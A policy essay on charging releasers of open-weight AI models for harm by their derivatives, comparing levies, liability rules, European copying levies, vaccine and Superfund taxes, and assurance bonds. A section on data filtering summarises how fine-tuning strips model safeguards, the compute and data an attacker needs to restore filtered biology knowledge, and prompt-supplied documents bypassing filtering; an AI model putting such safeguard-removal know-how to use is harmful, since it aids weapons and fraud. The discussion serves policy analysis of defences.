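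Hay and Spier also discuss taxes. A tax set correctly can get the quantity right, but by itself it gives makers too little reason to design safer products, so Hay and Spier suggest combining it with safety regulation or a negligence rule. A flat charge per release would have the same weakness. A charge that fell as the measured risk fell would avoid it, if somebody could measure that risk. The charge should also cover only the harm that solvent companies will not pay for. If derivatives of a model will do 5 million dollars of harm and solvent companies will pay for 2 million of it, the releaser should owe 3 million.

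### What a releaser can still do about derivatives

A releaser can supply filters that check a model's inputs and outputs, but users can switch them off, as Casper and colleagues note. People have also fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their built-in safeguards.

Filtering the training data is more promising, because removing a model's refusals reveals nothing about a subject the model never read about. The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, who trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and filtered documents about dangerous biology out of the data for some of them. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted these attacks more than ten times better than models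 protected by methods applied after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. So computation is not much of an obstacle for a releaser. But the filter also threw away many harmless documents, which could matter more for a model meant to help biologists.

The attack also took little computation. Training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes roughly 10¹⁹ operations, which one modern AI chip can do in a day, and an attacker could use far more computing power than that. Finding the text is probably harder, since 300 million tokens is about 2,000 books. A well-organised group with such a library might get past the filtering, but most people who modify open models do not have one.

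O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information it has not memorised when somebody supplies it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering removes knowledge but leaves the model's ability to reason about documents, and a model that reasons better can presumably do more with a document it has never seen.

Results for other subjects are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering, and does not produce lasting safeguards for narrow scientific topics or for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. One group found a version of filtering ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss, which suggests that the details matter a lot. Hacking is also hard to filter because the skills used to attack software are much the same as those used to defend it.

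Moonshot's more recent experience with K3.1 Pro fits this pattern. Without the hacking material, the model failed about twice as often on the company's benchmark, but further training had raised its hacking skill by much more than the filtering had lowered it.

Other researchers try to make finished weights harder to retrain, either by changing the training algorithm so that later fine-tuning has less effect or by training a model to "unlearn" a subject. Casper and colleagues treat these as defences to add to filtering. They warn that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome. That may be enough for the purposes of a charge, because a measure that stops nine out of ten would-be attackers reduces the expected harm, although the tenth may do the most damage.

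A releaser can also take precautions that don't change the weights. It can attack its own model before publication, as Casper and colleagues recommend, to learn what a determined fine-tuner could get from it. It can release the model in stages, first to trusted researchers or companies that run important systems, so that they have time to fix the weaknesses the model finds.

How much a releaser can do to prevent misuse depends on the harm. It has real options for biological weapons, weaker ones for hacking, and almost none for fraudulent emails. Writing a convincing email to a stranger is an ordinary use of language, so the only reliable way to keep that ability from fraudsters is not to publish the model. A charge for the risk of fraud would raise money and might stop some releases, but it would do little to make the models that are released safer.

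### The modifier's wrongdoing and the releaser's duty

One objection to charging the releaser is that someone else committed the wrong. Courts have often accepted this objection. Hay and Spier note that American courts traditionally refused to hold a manufacturer liable when a customer deliberately hurt someone with a product that worked as designed, and that lawsuits against gun makers had mostly failed.

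Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), points to an established principle of American negligence law that if the likelihood of a crime is what makes someone's conduct careless, the crime does not relieve that person of liability. In 2008 Florida's supreme court held that somebody who keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against a thief using it to kill. A releaser goes further than a careless laboratory, since it gives the weights to everyone. But most people who download a model want it for something harmless, which is unlikely to be true of people who steal anthrax.

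Another reply, from economics, is that it is fair for the wrongdoer to pay first, but when he cannot, someone else has to bear the loss. By default that is the victim, who had even less to do with the harm than the releaser. This is a good reason to compensate the victim, but it doesn't by itself show that the releaser should pay, because taxpayers could pay instead.

Ramakrishnan accepts that developers can be liable for what others do with their models and calls the opposite view indefensible. But he rejects strict liability for misuse and gives two examples. In one, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet. In the other, a model makes sending emails so efficient that a criminal can spread malware to more computers. He thinks virtually every court would refuse to hold the developer liable merely for releasing the model, and would be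 right to refuse.

Ramakrishnan's example of modification is a university that gets a model's weights from the developer and fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases. It does so negligently, and a patient receives a wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan argues that the university may have to pay, but that the original developer should not unless it had some reason to expect carelessness. Otherwise developers would be reluctant to share models for valuable purposes. People can also modify a general-purpose model in so many ways that its developer would struggle to foresee the risks or insure against them. He compares the developer to a company that makes a sound component. Courts have been reluctant to hold such a company strictly liable for a defective product that somebody else builds with the component.

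Hay and Spier's model leads to the same result for the university, because the university can pay. The two approaches differ when the fine-tuner is anonymous. Ramakrishnan would ask whether publishing the weights was careless, given what strangers were likely to do with them and the good the release would do. Hay and Spier's rule would make the releaser pay the shortfall however careful it had been. A charge due at release follows Hay and Spier, so anyone persuaded by Ramakrishnan's coding and email examples needs a reason why a charge in advance is fairer than strict liability afterwards. One possible reason is that the releaser can weigh a known charge before it publishes, whereas strict liability exposes it to claims of any size for years.

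Another objection is that the releaser gave the model away for free. Bryan Choi, a law professor, answers this objection in two articles. Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, compares donated software with donated food and blood. Under the common law, giving tainted food away rather than selling it made no difference to liability. Legislatures later gave donors limited protection. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, applies the argument to AI models. He traces the belief that open release brings immunity to charitable immunity, a now-discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits. In his view, a releaser's generosity and the benefits of its gift do not outweigh the reasons for requiring due care.

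This is a convincing answer to anyone who thinks that giving something away exempts the giver from responsibility, but it doesn't go far enough to support a charge. Choi argues that donors should have to take due care, whereas a releaser would owe a corrective charge even after taking due care. The comparison with food also fits some derivatives better than others. A model that could already help with weapons when it was released is like a donated tin that was already bad. A derivative whose dangerous skill came from later training is closer to a good tin that somebody opened and poisoned, and few people would blame the donor for that.

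Calling a model a product, as the Future of Life Institute's model bill does, would not settle whether its releaser is liable under existing law. Ramakrishnan notes that American product liability covers commercial sale and distribution. A company that releases weights to boost its other businesses is arguably distributing them commercially, but one with no such motive almost certainly isn't. Extending the rules to noncommercial releases could also make a hobbyist liable for putting a free model in a small app, because product liability can apply to everyone in the chain of distribution.

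### Control after release and other possible payers

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web-publishing project Drupal, makes a different objection in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). He argues that open weights divide control among several parties and that each should answer for the decisions it controls. The developer controls training, testing and release. The site that hosts the weights controls what it shows about their origin and which security checks it runs. Whoever builds a product controls what data and tools the model can use and when a person must approve its actions. The user is responsible for deliberate misuse. Drupal divides responsibility in this way. The owner of a fraudulent site that runs on its software is responsible for the site, while the project is responsible for how it handles reports of security flaws.

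The natural reply is that a charge at release falls on a decision the releaser does control. Buytaert concedes that when a model would greatly help somebody cause a catastrophe, there may be little that anyone can do once the developer has published it. He has in mind mass casualties or something comparable, not fraud or ordinary abuse, and in July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open model had reached that point. Even for such a model, he would have a government block the release only if doing so would reduce the danger rather than just move it to another country.

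Buytaert's principle works well for a customer-service product with a company behind it. It is much less useful for a person who fine-tunes a model at home to write malware. That person is the modifier, the product builder and the user at once, and nobody else has a say after the download. Only the developer's decisions remain, and a charge would fall on those. But his argument does imply a limit on the amount, since a releaser should not pay for the damage when a shop has given its sales agent permission to delete the customer database.

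Regulating fine-tuners directly is an obvious alternative, since they are closest to the harm. Williams and colleagues worry that fine-tuners are too numerous, too varied and increasing too quickly for this to be practical without stifling innovation. They expect that governments will need to make upstream developers reduce the risks of modification, and that rules for downstream developers may also be justified where those developers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This supports imposing duties on releasers, such as restricting what modifications are possible, but it does not support making them pay for whatever harm remains.

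Hosting sites can see more of the derivatives than the releaser can. Hugging Face can see what people upload and can take down a model advertised as a tool for fraud. A duty to remove such models seems reasonable and could reduce some harm at little expense. But a host sees only what people publish on its site, and a fraudster can keep a derivative private or distribute it in other ways. A charge on hosts would fall mostly on harmless uploads, and the hosts would probably pass it on to the uploaders.

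Companies that rent out computing power could check their customers, and this might work for a derivative on the scale of K3.1 Pro. It would not catch small fine-tunes. The attacks on O'Brien's filtered models took one chip for a day, and a customer renting that much looks like any other. Some people own a suitable chip and don't need to rent one.

Hay and Spier end with a case that shows how far liability could extend. Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a bomb made from fertiliser and diesel fuel and delivered in a rented truck. Hay and Spier ask whether the fertiliser manufacturer, the fuel company and the truck company should all be liable, and leave the question for further research. Shavell's test for extending liability narrows the list to parties that have money and can reduce the risk. A truck rental company can do very little about bombs without refusing ordinary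 customers. By the same test, a releaser is a fairly good payer for biological risk and a poor one for email fraud.

Someone who isn't responsible for the harm could also pay. Shavell mentions publicly financed funds for victims, and New Jersey had such a fund, with contributions from motor insurers, for people injured by drivers who could not pay. Taxpayers or the whole AI industry, including closed developers, could finance a similar fund for victims of anonymous derivatives. The fund would not make anyone more careful. Ramakrishnan also questions why such a scheme should cover only people injured by AI, since those hurt in other ways need the money just as much.

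### Why pay before the harm happens

Victims could in principle sue a careless releaser after the harm. One reason to make the releaser pay in advance is that the worst harms may cost more than the company could pay. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion whose model might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose among three sets of safety measures. The first costs $10 million and leaves a 1% chance of the catastrophe, the second costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5% chance, and the third costs $200 million and leaves a 0.1% chance.

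Ramakrishnan gives these figures without working out the totals. Under strict liability, the developer has to consider at most 5 billion dollars in losses, because it can't lose more than that in court, whereas a charge in advance would equal the full expected harm.

| Safety measures | Chance of catastrophe | Safety cost plus expected loss in court, strict liability | Safety cost plus advance charge |
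|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest, $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Middle, $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Most expensive, $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Society is best off if the developer takes the most expensive measures. Under strict liability, the developer chooses the cheapest, because an accident would bankrupt it whichever measures it took. Under a charge, it chooses the most expensive and can afford the 200 million dollars it then owes, though it could never have paid 200 billion in liability. Shavell similarly notes that a company running a chemical plant may be well able to pay for the harm it is expected to do but not for an actual accident.

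Ramakrishnan uses the example to defend negligence, but his figures support it only in part. If a court would accept the middle measures as reasonable care, the developer spends 50 million dollars, escapes liability and is better off than with the cheapest measures at 60 million. But if the court would require the most expensive measures, the developer does better to choose the cheapest and risk bankruptcy. He acknowledges that the incentive depends on how closely courts follow the reductions in risk. The advance charge avoids this problem, but it requires someone to distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 0.5% one in advance.

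Another reason to charge the original releaser is that a charge at release needs no proof of what happened in a particular attack. Ramakrishnan notes that a cyberattack victim will often find it harder to show that the attacker used a particular open model than a closed one, whose developer can keep records of use. A developer that fears lawsuits therefore has a perverse reason to publish the weights. Negligence liability partly offsets this incentive because a court may consider the decision to publish careless, but strict liability does not offset it. Under a charge at release, the releaser would gain nothing from the missing records.

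Lawsuits can also discourage developers from looking for dangers, because what they find may later be used as evidence against them. An upfront charge avoids this problem only if it does not depend on the developer's own tests. If each worrying result raises the charge, the developer still has a reason not to look, and an independent tester would have to do the testing.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, argues that negligence fails when no known precaution would have prevented the harm, because a court can't find that anyone was careless. A charge without fault would still apply. Ramakrishnan replies that publishing a model can itself be careless, just as a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to take. That seems right for an extremely dangerous model. But if releasing a model was reasonable on balance and it still does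 some harm, a court would find no fault and the victims would get nothing. A charge would cover that harm, so much of the disagreement is about whether it is fair to make a releaser pay for a reasonable decision.

Charging releasers before anyone has shown fault also has drawbacks. Under negligence law, a court looks at what a particular developer did and does not hold a careful one liable. A flat charge makes careful and careless releasers pay the same amount. Even a charge that varies with risk depends on a forecast, so some releasers will pay for harm that never happens.

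A lawsuit also brings out facts. Families suing OpenAI over suicides have alleged that it squeezed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into a week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the damage a lawsuit does to a company's reputation deters it more than the money does, and a routine charge does no such damage. Victims may also get less from a charge, because money paid to the treasury compensates nobody unless the law sets up a fund.

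Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits alone are not enough and calls for regulation that applies before harm occurs. Developers would be legally required to investigate and reduce the risks of their models, and independent experts or officials could check their work. This would address carelessness without putting a price on the harm that remains. A legislature could combine such duties with a charge, but it would have to decide whether to keep negligence claims. If it kept them, a careless releaser could pay twice for the same harm unless courts deducted the charge from the damages. If it abolished them, a releaser that had paid the charge would face little penalty for being careless about anything the charge failed to measure.

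## A levy paid at release

A non-refundable levy at release is the easiest of the three instruments to administer. It doesn't tie up the releaser's capital for years, as a bond would, and the state collects it while the releaser still exists and still wants to publish. But because the amount is fixed at release, the levy gives the releaser no reason to do anything about its model afterwards. It can influence the releaser only through how the regulator calculates the amount.

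### The formula

The levy, L, is

L = p × D × T

Here p is the probability of harm that the release adds each year, D is the size of the harm in money, and T is the number of years the model stays relevant. If there are several kinds of harm, the regulator works out the product for each and adds them up. For a rare disaster, p is a small fraction. For fraud, which happens every day, it makes more sense to replace p × D with the extra damage expected per year.

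The probability p covers only marginal risk, and D should exclude harm that solvent companies will pay for themselves. T runs until the release stops making a difference, usually because somebody has published a better open model and people who want to do harm have switched to it. That can happen quickly, as when Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook K3 a hundred days after K3's weights came out. But a model that runs on a laptop may stay relevant long after a larger one has beaten it, because most people can't run the larger one.

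The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one, even if each looks acceptable. A levy handles this better than a rule that only blocks releases above some limit, because each company pays for the risk it adds. But a levy works badly if two companies plan to publish equally capable models in the same month. The second can argue that its release adds almost no risk, since anyone can already download the first model. The first can argue that it only brought the harm forward by a few weeks, since its rival was going to publish anyway. Both arguments are correct, and together they leave nearly all of the harm unpaid for. A regulator could compare every release in a year with the models available on 1 January. Both companies would then be charged in full for the same harm, but this is probably the smaller problem,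 because the regulator could split the bill between them.

### Four things to charge for

The regulator can't observe L, so it has to base the levy on something it can. Faivre and Cen advise choosing a quantity the taxpayer can still reduce, since otherwise the tax can't change anyone's behavior. The four obvious candidates are the release itself, the model's capability tier, the number of downloads and the risk that testers measure.

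Moonshot's K3.1 Pro is a convenient case for comparing possible bases for the levy. The company had two versions and published the one without the hacking material, which scored 81% on its benchmark, while the other scored 90.5%. A good levy base would have made it cheaper to release the version without that material.

A flat fee would have been the same for both versions, but it would affect how many models a company publishes. A releaser might drop the smaller members of a model family, and it would hesitate to publish a corrected version if that counted as another release, so the law would have to exempt corrections. The fee would burden universities and hobbyists most. It makes more sense as a way to pay for testing, much as American tobacco companies pay fees that help finance the agency regulating them.

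Capability tiers charge more for more powerful models. The tiers are easiest to draw by size or training computation, but the two versions of K3.1 Pro presumably took about the same computation. The law professor Gabriel Weil told Daniel Filan, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that the comparison with a carbon tax fails here. Every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, whereas two AI systems of the same size may differ greatly in how much care their developers took.

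A smaller model can even pose a greater risk than a larger one. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so misuse of those models is concentrated among well-resourced groups. Far more fraudsters could run a model a hundredth of the size.

Tiers based on test scores could separate the two versions, but only if a boundary fell between 81% and 90.5%. With a boundary at 85%, Moonshot would have saved money by removing the hacking material, but it could have saved the same amount by training a little less. With boundaries at 70% and 95%, it would have saved nothing. Tiers therefore give releasers a strong reason to lower their scores only when they are just above a boundary.

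A charge per download would also have ignored the difference between the versions, unless the safer one attracted fewer people. It is the only one of the four that grows with use, which seems right for harms such as fraud, where more users probably means more fraudsters. But for a biological weapon, a single download by the wrong person is enough. The download count also measures popularity, and so most of the model's benefit to others. At ten cents a download, OpenAI would owe over 300,000 dollars a month for gpt-oss-120b, which it gives away. It could respond by requiring payment or registration, or by letting other sites distribute the file and no longer counting downloads. A competitor could also run up the bill by automating downloads.

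The last option is to charge for measured risk. An independent laboratory would fine-tune the model as an attacker might, test what it can then do, and convert the result into p and D. This is the only base that would reliably have rewarded Moonshot for publishing the safer version, and it is the hardest to build. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, nobody has yet set risk thresholds specific to open-weight models, so the regulator would have to invent its own scale. The framework estimates risk from the model's capability, the people who might misuse it, the settings where others deploy it and society's ability to cope. A releaser influences only the first, so its levy could rise because hospitals had neglected their software. The increase would be economically correct, since expected harm would be higher, but releasers would find it hard to accept.

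Weil objects more generally that if the state could assess a model's risk at release, it could simply decide whether to allow the release. Weil concedes that a tax might still be useful because the benefits are uncertain. This concession is important because a testing laboratory may learn something about a model's dangers but knows very little about what the model is worth to its releaser. A levy leaves that judgment to the releaser, although it doesn't account for the benefit to everyone else.

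### Trout's fee for each training run

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) makes the most detailed proposal for charging AI developers in advance. It concerns disasters too large for any private insurer. Governments already cover some risks of this kind, such as terrorism and nuclear power plant accidents. Under Trout's AI Disaster Insurance Program, the government would indemnify developers against such losses, and developers would have to pay a fee in return. No government could pay out after human extinction, so the fee for that risk would be purely a corrective tax, as Trout accepts.

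Developers would have to participate if their models exceeded a threshold of "effective compute", which is the number of operations in the training run multiplied by a government agency's estimate of how efficient the training methods are. They would pay for each training run, preferably more for runs with more effective compute. The agency would put a cost on each type of disaster, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would provide the probabilities. One of Trout's sample questions is how likely a given disaster is, within a given time, for an AI trained with a given amount of compute. This is close to asking the experts for p and T, while the agency provides D.

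Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research through a matching rule called quadratic financing. The rule takes the square root of each contribution to a project, adds the roots and squares the sum to get the project's total funding. If four developers give a project 1 million dollars each, the project gets 16 million, of which the government adds 12 million. If a single developer gives 4 million, the government adds nothing. The rule favours research that many developers find useful but that each would be tempted to leave to the others.

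Trout criticises the fees that the American government charged nuclear operators for a similar guarantee. The government calculated each fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power output by fixed numbers, so the fee can't have encouraged operators to be more careful about anything except the plant's size. A fee that depends on effective compute has a similar fault. A developer can lower it by training a smaller model, but its own safety work lowers the fee only if the experts revise their estimates in the next survey, which would lower its competitors' fees too. Individualised fees, which Trout also mentions, would solve this, but the experts would then have to judge each company as well as each quantity of computation.

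The proposal does not distinguish open from closed release. A developer owes the fee for the training run, whether it keeps the weights on its own servers or publishes them on Hugging Face. It has already paid by the time it decides whether to publish, so publishing does not raise the fee, even if it greatly increases the risk. If the experts answered with an average model in mind, closed developers would pay too much and releasers too little.

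To turn this into a release levy, the regulator would have to split the payment. The developer would pay for the risk of the closed model after training, then pay on publication for the extra harm expected from making the weights public. The survey would need separate questions about the model with its weights private and with them public. Covering only catastrophes would also be too narrow, because it would leave out fraud and most hacking. Trout also wants developers to be strictly and exclusively liable for the risks the program covers. Exclusive liability makes sense while the developer controls the model, but with open weights it would excuse a rich company that fine-tuned the model badly and caused the disaster.

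Charging the fee on each training run is worth keeping, because a derivative such as K3.1 Pro would presumably incur its own fee if its further training exceeded the threshold.

### The European levy on blank media

Trout's program is only a proposal, but Europe has a long record of charging one group of companies for what strangers do with their products. When people copy music or films at home, composers and film-makers lose some sales, and nobody can find out who copied what. Many countries therefore charge the makers and importers of blank discs, phones and computers, and pass the money to the rightholders. The legal basis in the EU is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/29/EC* (2001), which allows member states to let private individuals copy works for non-commercial ends, provided that rightholders receive "fair compensation". Under the directive, the possible harm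 to rightholders is a useful criterion for setting the amount, and there may be no obligation to pay where the harm is minimal.

The EU's copyright directive does not specify who should pay compensation for private copying. That question reached the Court of Justice of the European Union after a Spanish collecting society demanded a levy from Padawan, a company that sold blank discs and MP3 players. Padawan objected that it owed the levy on every item, whatever the buyer wanted it for. In *Padawan SL v Sociedad General de Autores y Editores de España (SGAE)* (2010), the court ruled that states may charge the companies that supply the equipment, because private copiers are hard to identify and each one does very little harm. When equipment is sold to private individuals, the law may presume that they use all of its functions, so nobody has to show that they actually copied anything. But the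 levy must be linked to private copying, so a state may not charge for equipment that is clearly reserved for other uses.

The first part of the ruling helps the case for a release levy, because the court accepted that a company can owe money for harm that other people do, without anyone proving a particular act or naming the person responsible. But two of the court's reasons don't carry over to open weights. The court approved of charging suppliers because they can pass the cost on to the people who copy, and a releaser that gives its weights away can't do that. The court also let states presume that private buyers make copies. That is a reasonable presumption about someone who buys a blank disc, but most people who download a model will never harm anybody, so a release levy would have to rest on a forecast about a small minority.

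The rule against indiscriminate charges does carry over. A levy on every open model, including ones that predict the weather or sort photographs, would be like a levy on a hospital's blank discs. The court ruled similarly in *Hewlett-Packard v Reprobel* (2015), a Belgian case about printers, holding that compensation must distinguish private copiers from other users. It also objected to a scheme in which manufacturers paid a lump sum in advance, based only on how fast a machine could copy, without proper refunds. Speed is a measure of a printer's capability, and the court reasoned that capability alone is not enough to estimate harm.

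Setting the rates is easier for copying than it would be for AI. Collecting societies survey people about what they copy, and the copied works have market prices. According to minutes published by the French Ministry of Culture (2026), France's reference price for music was that of a downloaded track, 63 cents before tax, and its reference price for a book was that of the paper edition less 30%. There are no comparable prices for the damage that a model's derivatives do.

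Private copying levies raised 1.06 billion euros worldwide in 2024, most of it in Europe, according to CISAC's *New Private Copying Global Study highlights the continued importance of private copying* (2026). CISAC is the international confederation of authors' societies, which benefit from the levies, so it has reason to present them favourably. In its full study, *Private Copying Global Study 2026*, CISAC estimates that they cost between 1.14 and 3.19 euros per person a year. Revenue has been stable since 2017 in nominal terms but has fallen after inflation. Meanwhile, people have largely moved from copying to streaming, a change in behaviour that CISAC itself calls dramatic. Some of the copying may just have moved to phones, but such steady revenue during so large a change suggests that the rates depend at least as much on negotiation as on measured harm.

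The most persistent complaint is over-charging, because the levy was never meant for companies that buy phones and computers for work. Wolters Kluwer's *Exemptions and compensation schemes for commercial users* describes how the Court of Justice has since dealt with bluechip, a German computer maker that owed the levy on machines sold to business customers. States may presume that people also copy privately on such machines, because an employee may take the laptop home or the company may sell it on. But the supplier must be able to rebut the presumption, for example with a written declaration from the customer, and anyone who has paid the levy without owing it must have a refund procedure that isn't excessively difficult.

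France's private copying levy shows how such a procedure can fail. It raised about 300 million euros in 2021, mostly from mobile phones, according to the French Ministry of Culture's *Government Report to Parliament on Private Copying Compensation* (2022). In *Conditions de remboursement ou d'exonération de la RCP*, the deputy Philippe Latombe quoted government inspectors who had found that exemptions and refunds for professional use covered only about 7% of phones. A bill in the Assemblée nationale cites the same inspectors as finding that about 40 to 50 million euros a year came from buyers who should have been exempt or refunded. That is 13 to 17% of the 2021 revenue. The bill attributes this to complicated paperwork, which discourages companies from applying.

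One argument for exempting low-risk models from a release levy from the start, instead of making their releasers claim refunds, is the cost of proving that a model is harmless. Alibaba can afford to commission the tests for a small model, but a university department probably can't, so it would either pay the levy or not release the model.

The European levy also does nothing to reduce copying. It compensates a known group of victims fairly well, but it has never been a corrective charge, because phone makers don't design phones that copy less in order to pay less.

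### Chemicals and vaccines

The American Superfund tax comes closer to solving the problem of payers who have disappeared. It applies to 42 basic chemicals, such as benzene and chlorine, at rates from 44 cents to 9.74 dollars a ton. The money helps the federal government clean up contaminated land, including sites whose polluters are bankrupt or unknown, while polluters who can still be found remain liable for the cost. A release levy would need the same arrangement, with lawsuits against modifiers who can pay and a fund for the harm done by the rest. But a chemical company owes the same amount per ton however carefully it or its customers dispose of the waste, so the tax gives nobody a reason to be careful. The tax also depends on Congress, which let it lapse at the end of 1995 and brought it back only in July 2022. The present version expires at the end of 2031.

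The vaccine tax is 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against, so a dose of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is taxed $2.25. The tax finances a trust fund for people injured by vaccines, who can receive compensation without proving that anyone was careless. In exchange, they generally have to apply to the fund before they can sue the manufacturer. Like open models, vaccines do far more good than harm. Lawmakers do not want to discourage them, and the tax is small enough to avoid doing so.

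The vaccine tax is a discouraging precedent for anyone who wants a levy based on measured risk. When it began in 1988, the tax was $4.56 for a dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, and 6 cents for the version without the whooping cough component, which people then blamed for most of the injuries. Congress replaced these risk-based rates with the flat 75 cents in 1997, even though officials could count the claims for each vaccine.

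Compensation is also simpler for vaccines, because a patient knows which vaccine she received and when. The victim of a fraudulent email does not know which model wrote it, if any, so a fund for derivatives would have to either pay people without evidence that a model was involved or turn most of them away.

### Exempting open weights, and paying for permission

Faivre and Cen mention that a legislature might instead exempt open-weight models from AI taxes aimed at harms that companies cause in pursuit of profit. The reason would presumably be that a company earns less from weights it gives away, while other people gain more.

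However, such an exemption would give developers a reason to publish their models' weights, because only closed models would be taxed. Many releasers also sell access to their own open models, so the law would have to say whether that income is exempt. Elsewhere in the paper, Faivre and Cen write that the unrestricted availability of powerful models without safeguards does irreversible harm, and that taxes on such harm should apply close to the original decision. This supports a release levy. The exemption and the levy are compatible if the two taxes have different purposes. A country could exempt open models from a tax on AI profits and still charge for the derivative risk of the few that are dangerous.

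They also object that companies may treat any levy as the price of doing something harmful and feel entitled to do it once they have paid. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a similar effect at day-care centres in Israel. When the centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, and they kept doing so after the centres dropped the fine.

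A corrective charge prices harm without forbidding it, so in one sense this is how it is supposed to work. The objection has force when the levy is too low, which is likely for rare disasters that nobody can price, or when paying it replaces other duties. The second danger is real in the United States. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass tax laws by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other laws need sixty votes in the Senate. A levy might therefore pass without any duty to test the model or protect the public, and releasers could then say that they had complied with the law.

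Some harms don't belong in the formula. Faivre and Cen think that pricing privacy violations or discrimination may be wrong in principle, because it implies that a certain amount is acceptable if somebody pays. The objection is stronger for synthetic child sexual abuse material, because no legislature would want to calculate how much of it a releaser has paid for. Rules about what image generators may be trained on and what hosts must remove are a better way to deal with it.

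### Rebates for safer releases

A regulator can charge by tier and give a rebate for measures that demonstrably lower the expected harm. This is simpler than charging for measured risk and has some of the same benefits. Faivre and Cen discuss tax reductions for systems that do well on public benchmarks for safety, fairness or privacy, but warn that companies may learn to pass the benchmarks without reducing the risk much.

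European copyright law already has a similar rule. Under the 2001 directive, fair compensation has to take account of whether rightholders use technical measures against copying. Golunova (2026) reports in *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the private copying exception* that the court ruled in April 2026, in a dispute involving HP and Dell, that songs and films a streaming app stores on a phone for offline use are not private copies. This is partly because encryption stops the user from getting at the file outside the app. Where the encryption works, there is no private copying to compensate. Streaming users don't control that encryption, but users of open weights have the whole model and can remove its safeguards, so a rebate has to depend on how much protection remains after someone has tried to remove them.

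This rules out rebates for training a model to refuse harmful requests, because fine-tuning removes the refusals cheaply. Filtering the training data is a better candidate for a rebate.

K3.1 Pro shows how large a rebate might be. K3 was already public with a score of 33.3%, so only the increase over that counts. Removing the hacking material cut the increase by a sixth, from 57.2 percentage points to 47.7. If harm rose in proportion to the score, Moonshot would deserve a sixth off the part of its levy that covers hacking. Nobody has shown that harm rises in that way, and Moonshot ran the test itself, on its own benchmark.

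Better evidence would come from an independent tester with questions that the releaser has never seen. The tester would need both versions of the model, identical except for the safety measure, and would try to restore the ability that the measure removed. The tester should spend as much on this attack as a serious criminal group could afford, and should also try putting the missing documents in the safer model's prompt. The rebate would then depend on the gap that remains between the two versions after the attack.

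Training a second version of a very large model just to earn a rebate would be expensive, unless the releaser has one anyway, as Moonshot did. Regulators might accept results from smaller models trained in the same way, though they would be less confident that those results hold at full size. They would also have to check that the comparison is fair, because a releaser could make its unpublished version unusually dangerous by adding hacking material it would never otherwise have used, then claim credit for leaving that material out of the released version.

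A rebate could also encourage releasers to plant a fingerprint in the weights, which they now have no reason to do. The tester would check that the fingerprint survives fine-tuning, merging and distillation. The discount should be small because a fingerprint does not directly prevent harm, but the fingerprint would help investigators trace a harmful model to its source, and sometimes to a modifier who has the money to pay.

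## Bonds and compulsory insurance

A releaser that pays a levy does not get the money back, even if no harm follows. It does get an assurance bond back if no harm occurs, and with insurance, an insurer pays if harm does occur. Oil drillers and nuclear operators have operated under bonds and insurance for decades, but these arrangements work for them largely because inspectors can visit their sites.

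### How an assurance bond works

The simplest assurance bond is the deposit on a glass bottle. A customer pays in advance for the nuisance of littering and gets the money back by returning the bottle. Costanza and Perrings (1990), in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, proposed a larger version for companies whose activities might damage the environment in ways nobody can yet predict.

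Under their scheme, the company pays ordinary charges for known damage. The regulator then estimates the largest damage the activity might do, and the company puts that amount in an interest-bearing escrow account that it cannot draw on. If damage occurs, the money pays for repairs and compensates victims. The company recovers the deposit and part of the interest only if it can prove that the suspected damage has not occurred or will not occur. *An experimental analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system* (Cornwell and Costanza, 1994) adds that independent scientists should advise on the worst case, that the bond should run for a period fixed in advance, and that a company that does less than the worst damage should get back the difference.

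The most unusual feature of a bond is that the company has to show it did no harm, whereas in a lawsuit the victim has to show that it did. This gives the company a financial reason to pay for research that could provide evidence of safety. Perrings's *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research* is about activities without historical precedent, whose effects can be learned only through experiments beforehand. Releasing a model with new abilities is arguably such an activity.

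Cornwell and Costanza tested bonds with a computer game. Each player ran a company for 60 simulated years and chose how much to produce and how much to spend on reducing waste. At first the company paid for environmental damage after it happened, in amounts that varied at random to imitate the uncertainty of fines and lawsuits. Between years 20 and 40, the game switched to a bond. In their preliminary results, players made more profit per unit of waste under the bond. But the bond always came second, when players had more practice, so I would not put much weight on the result.

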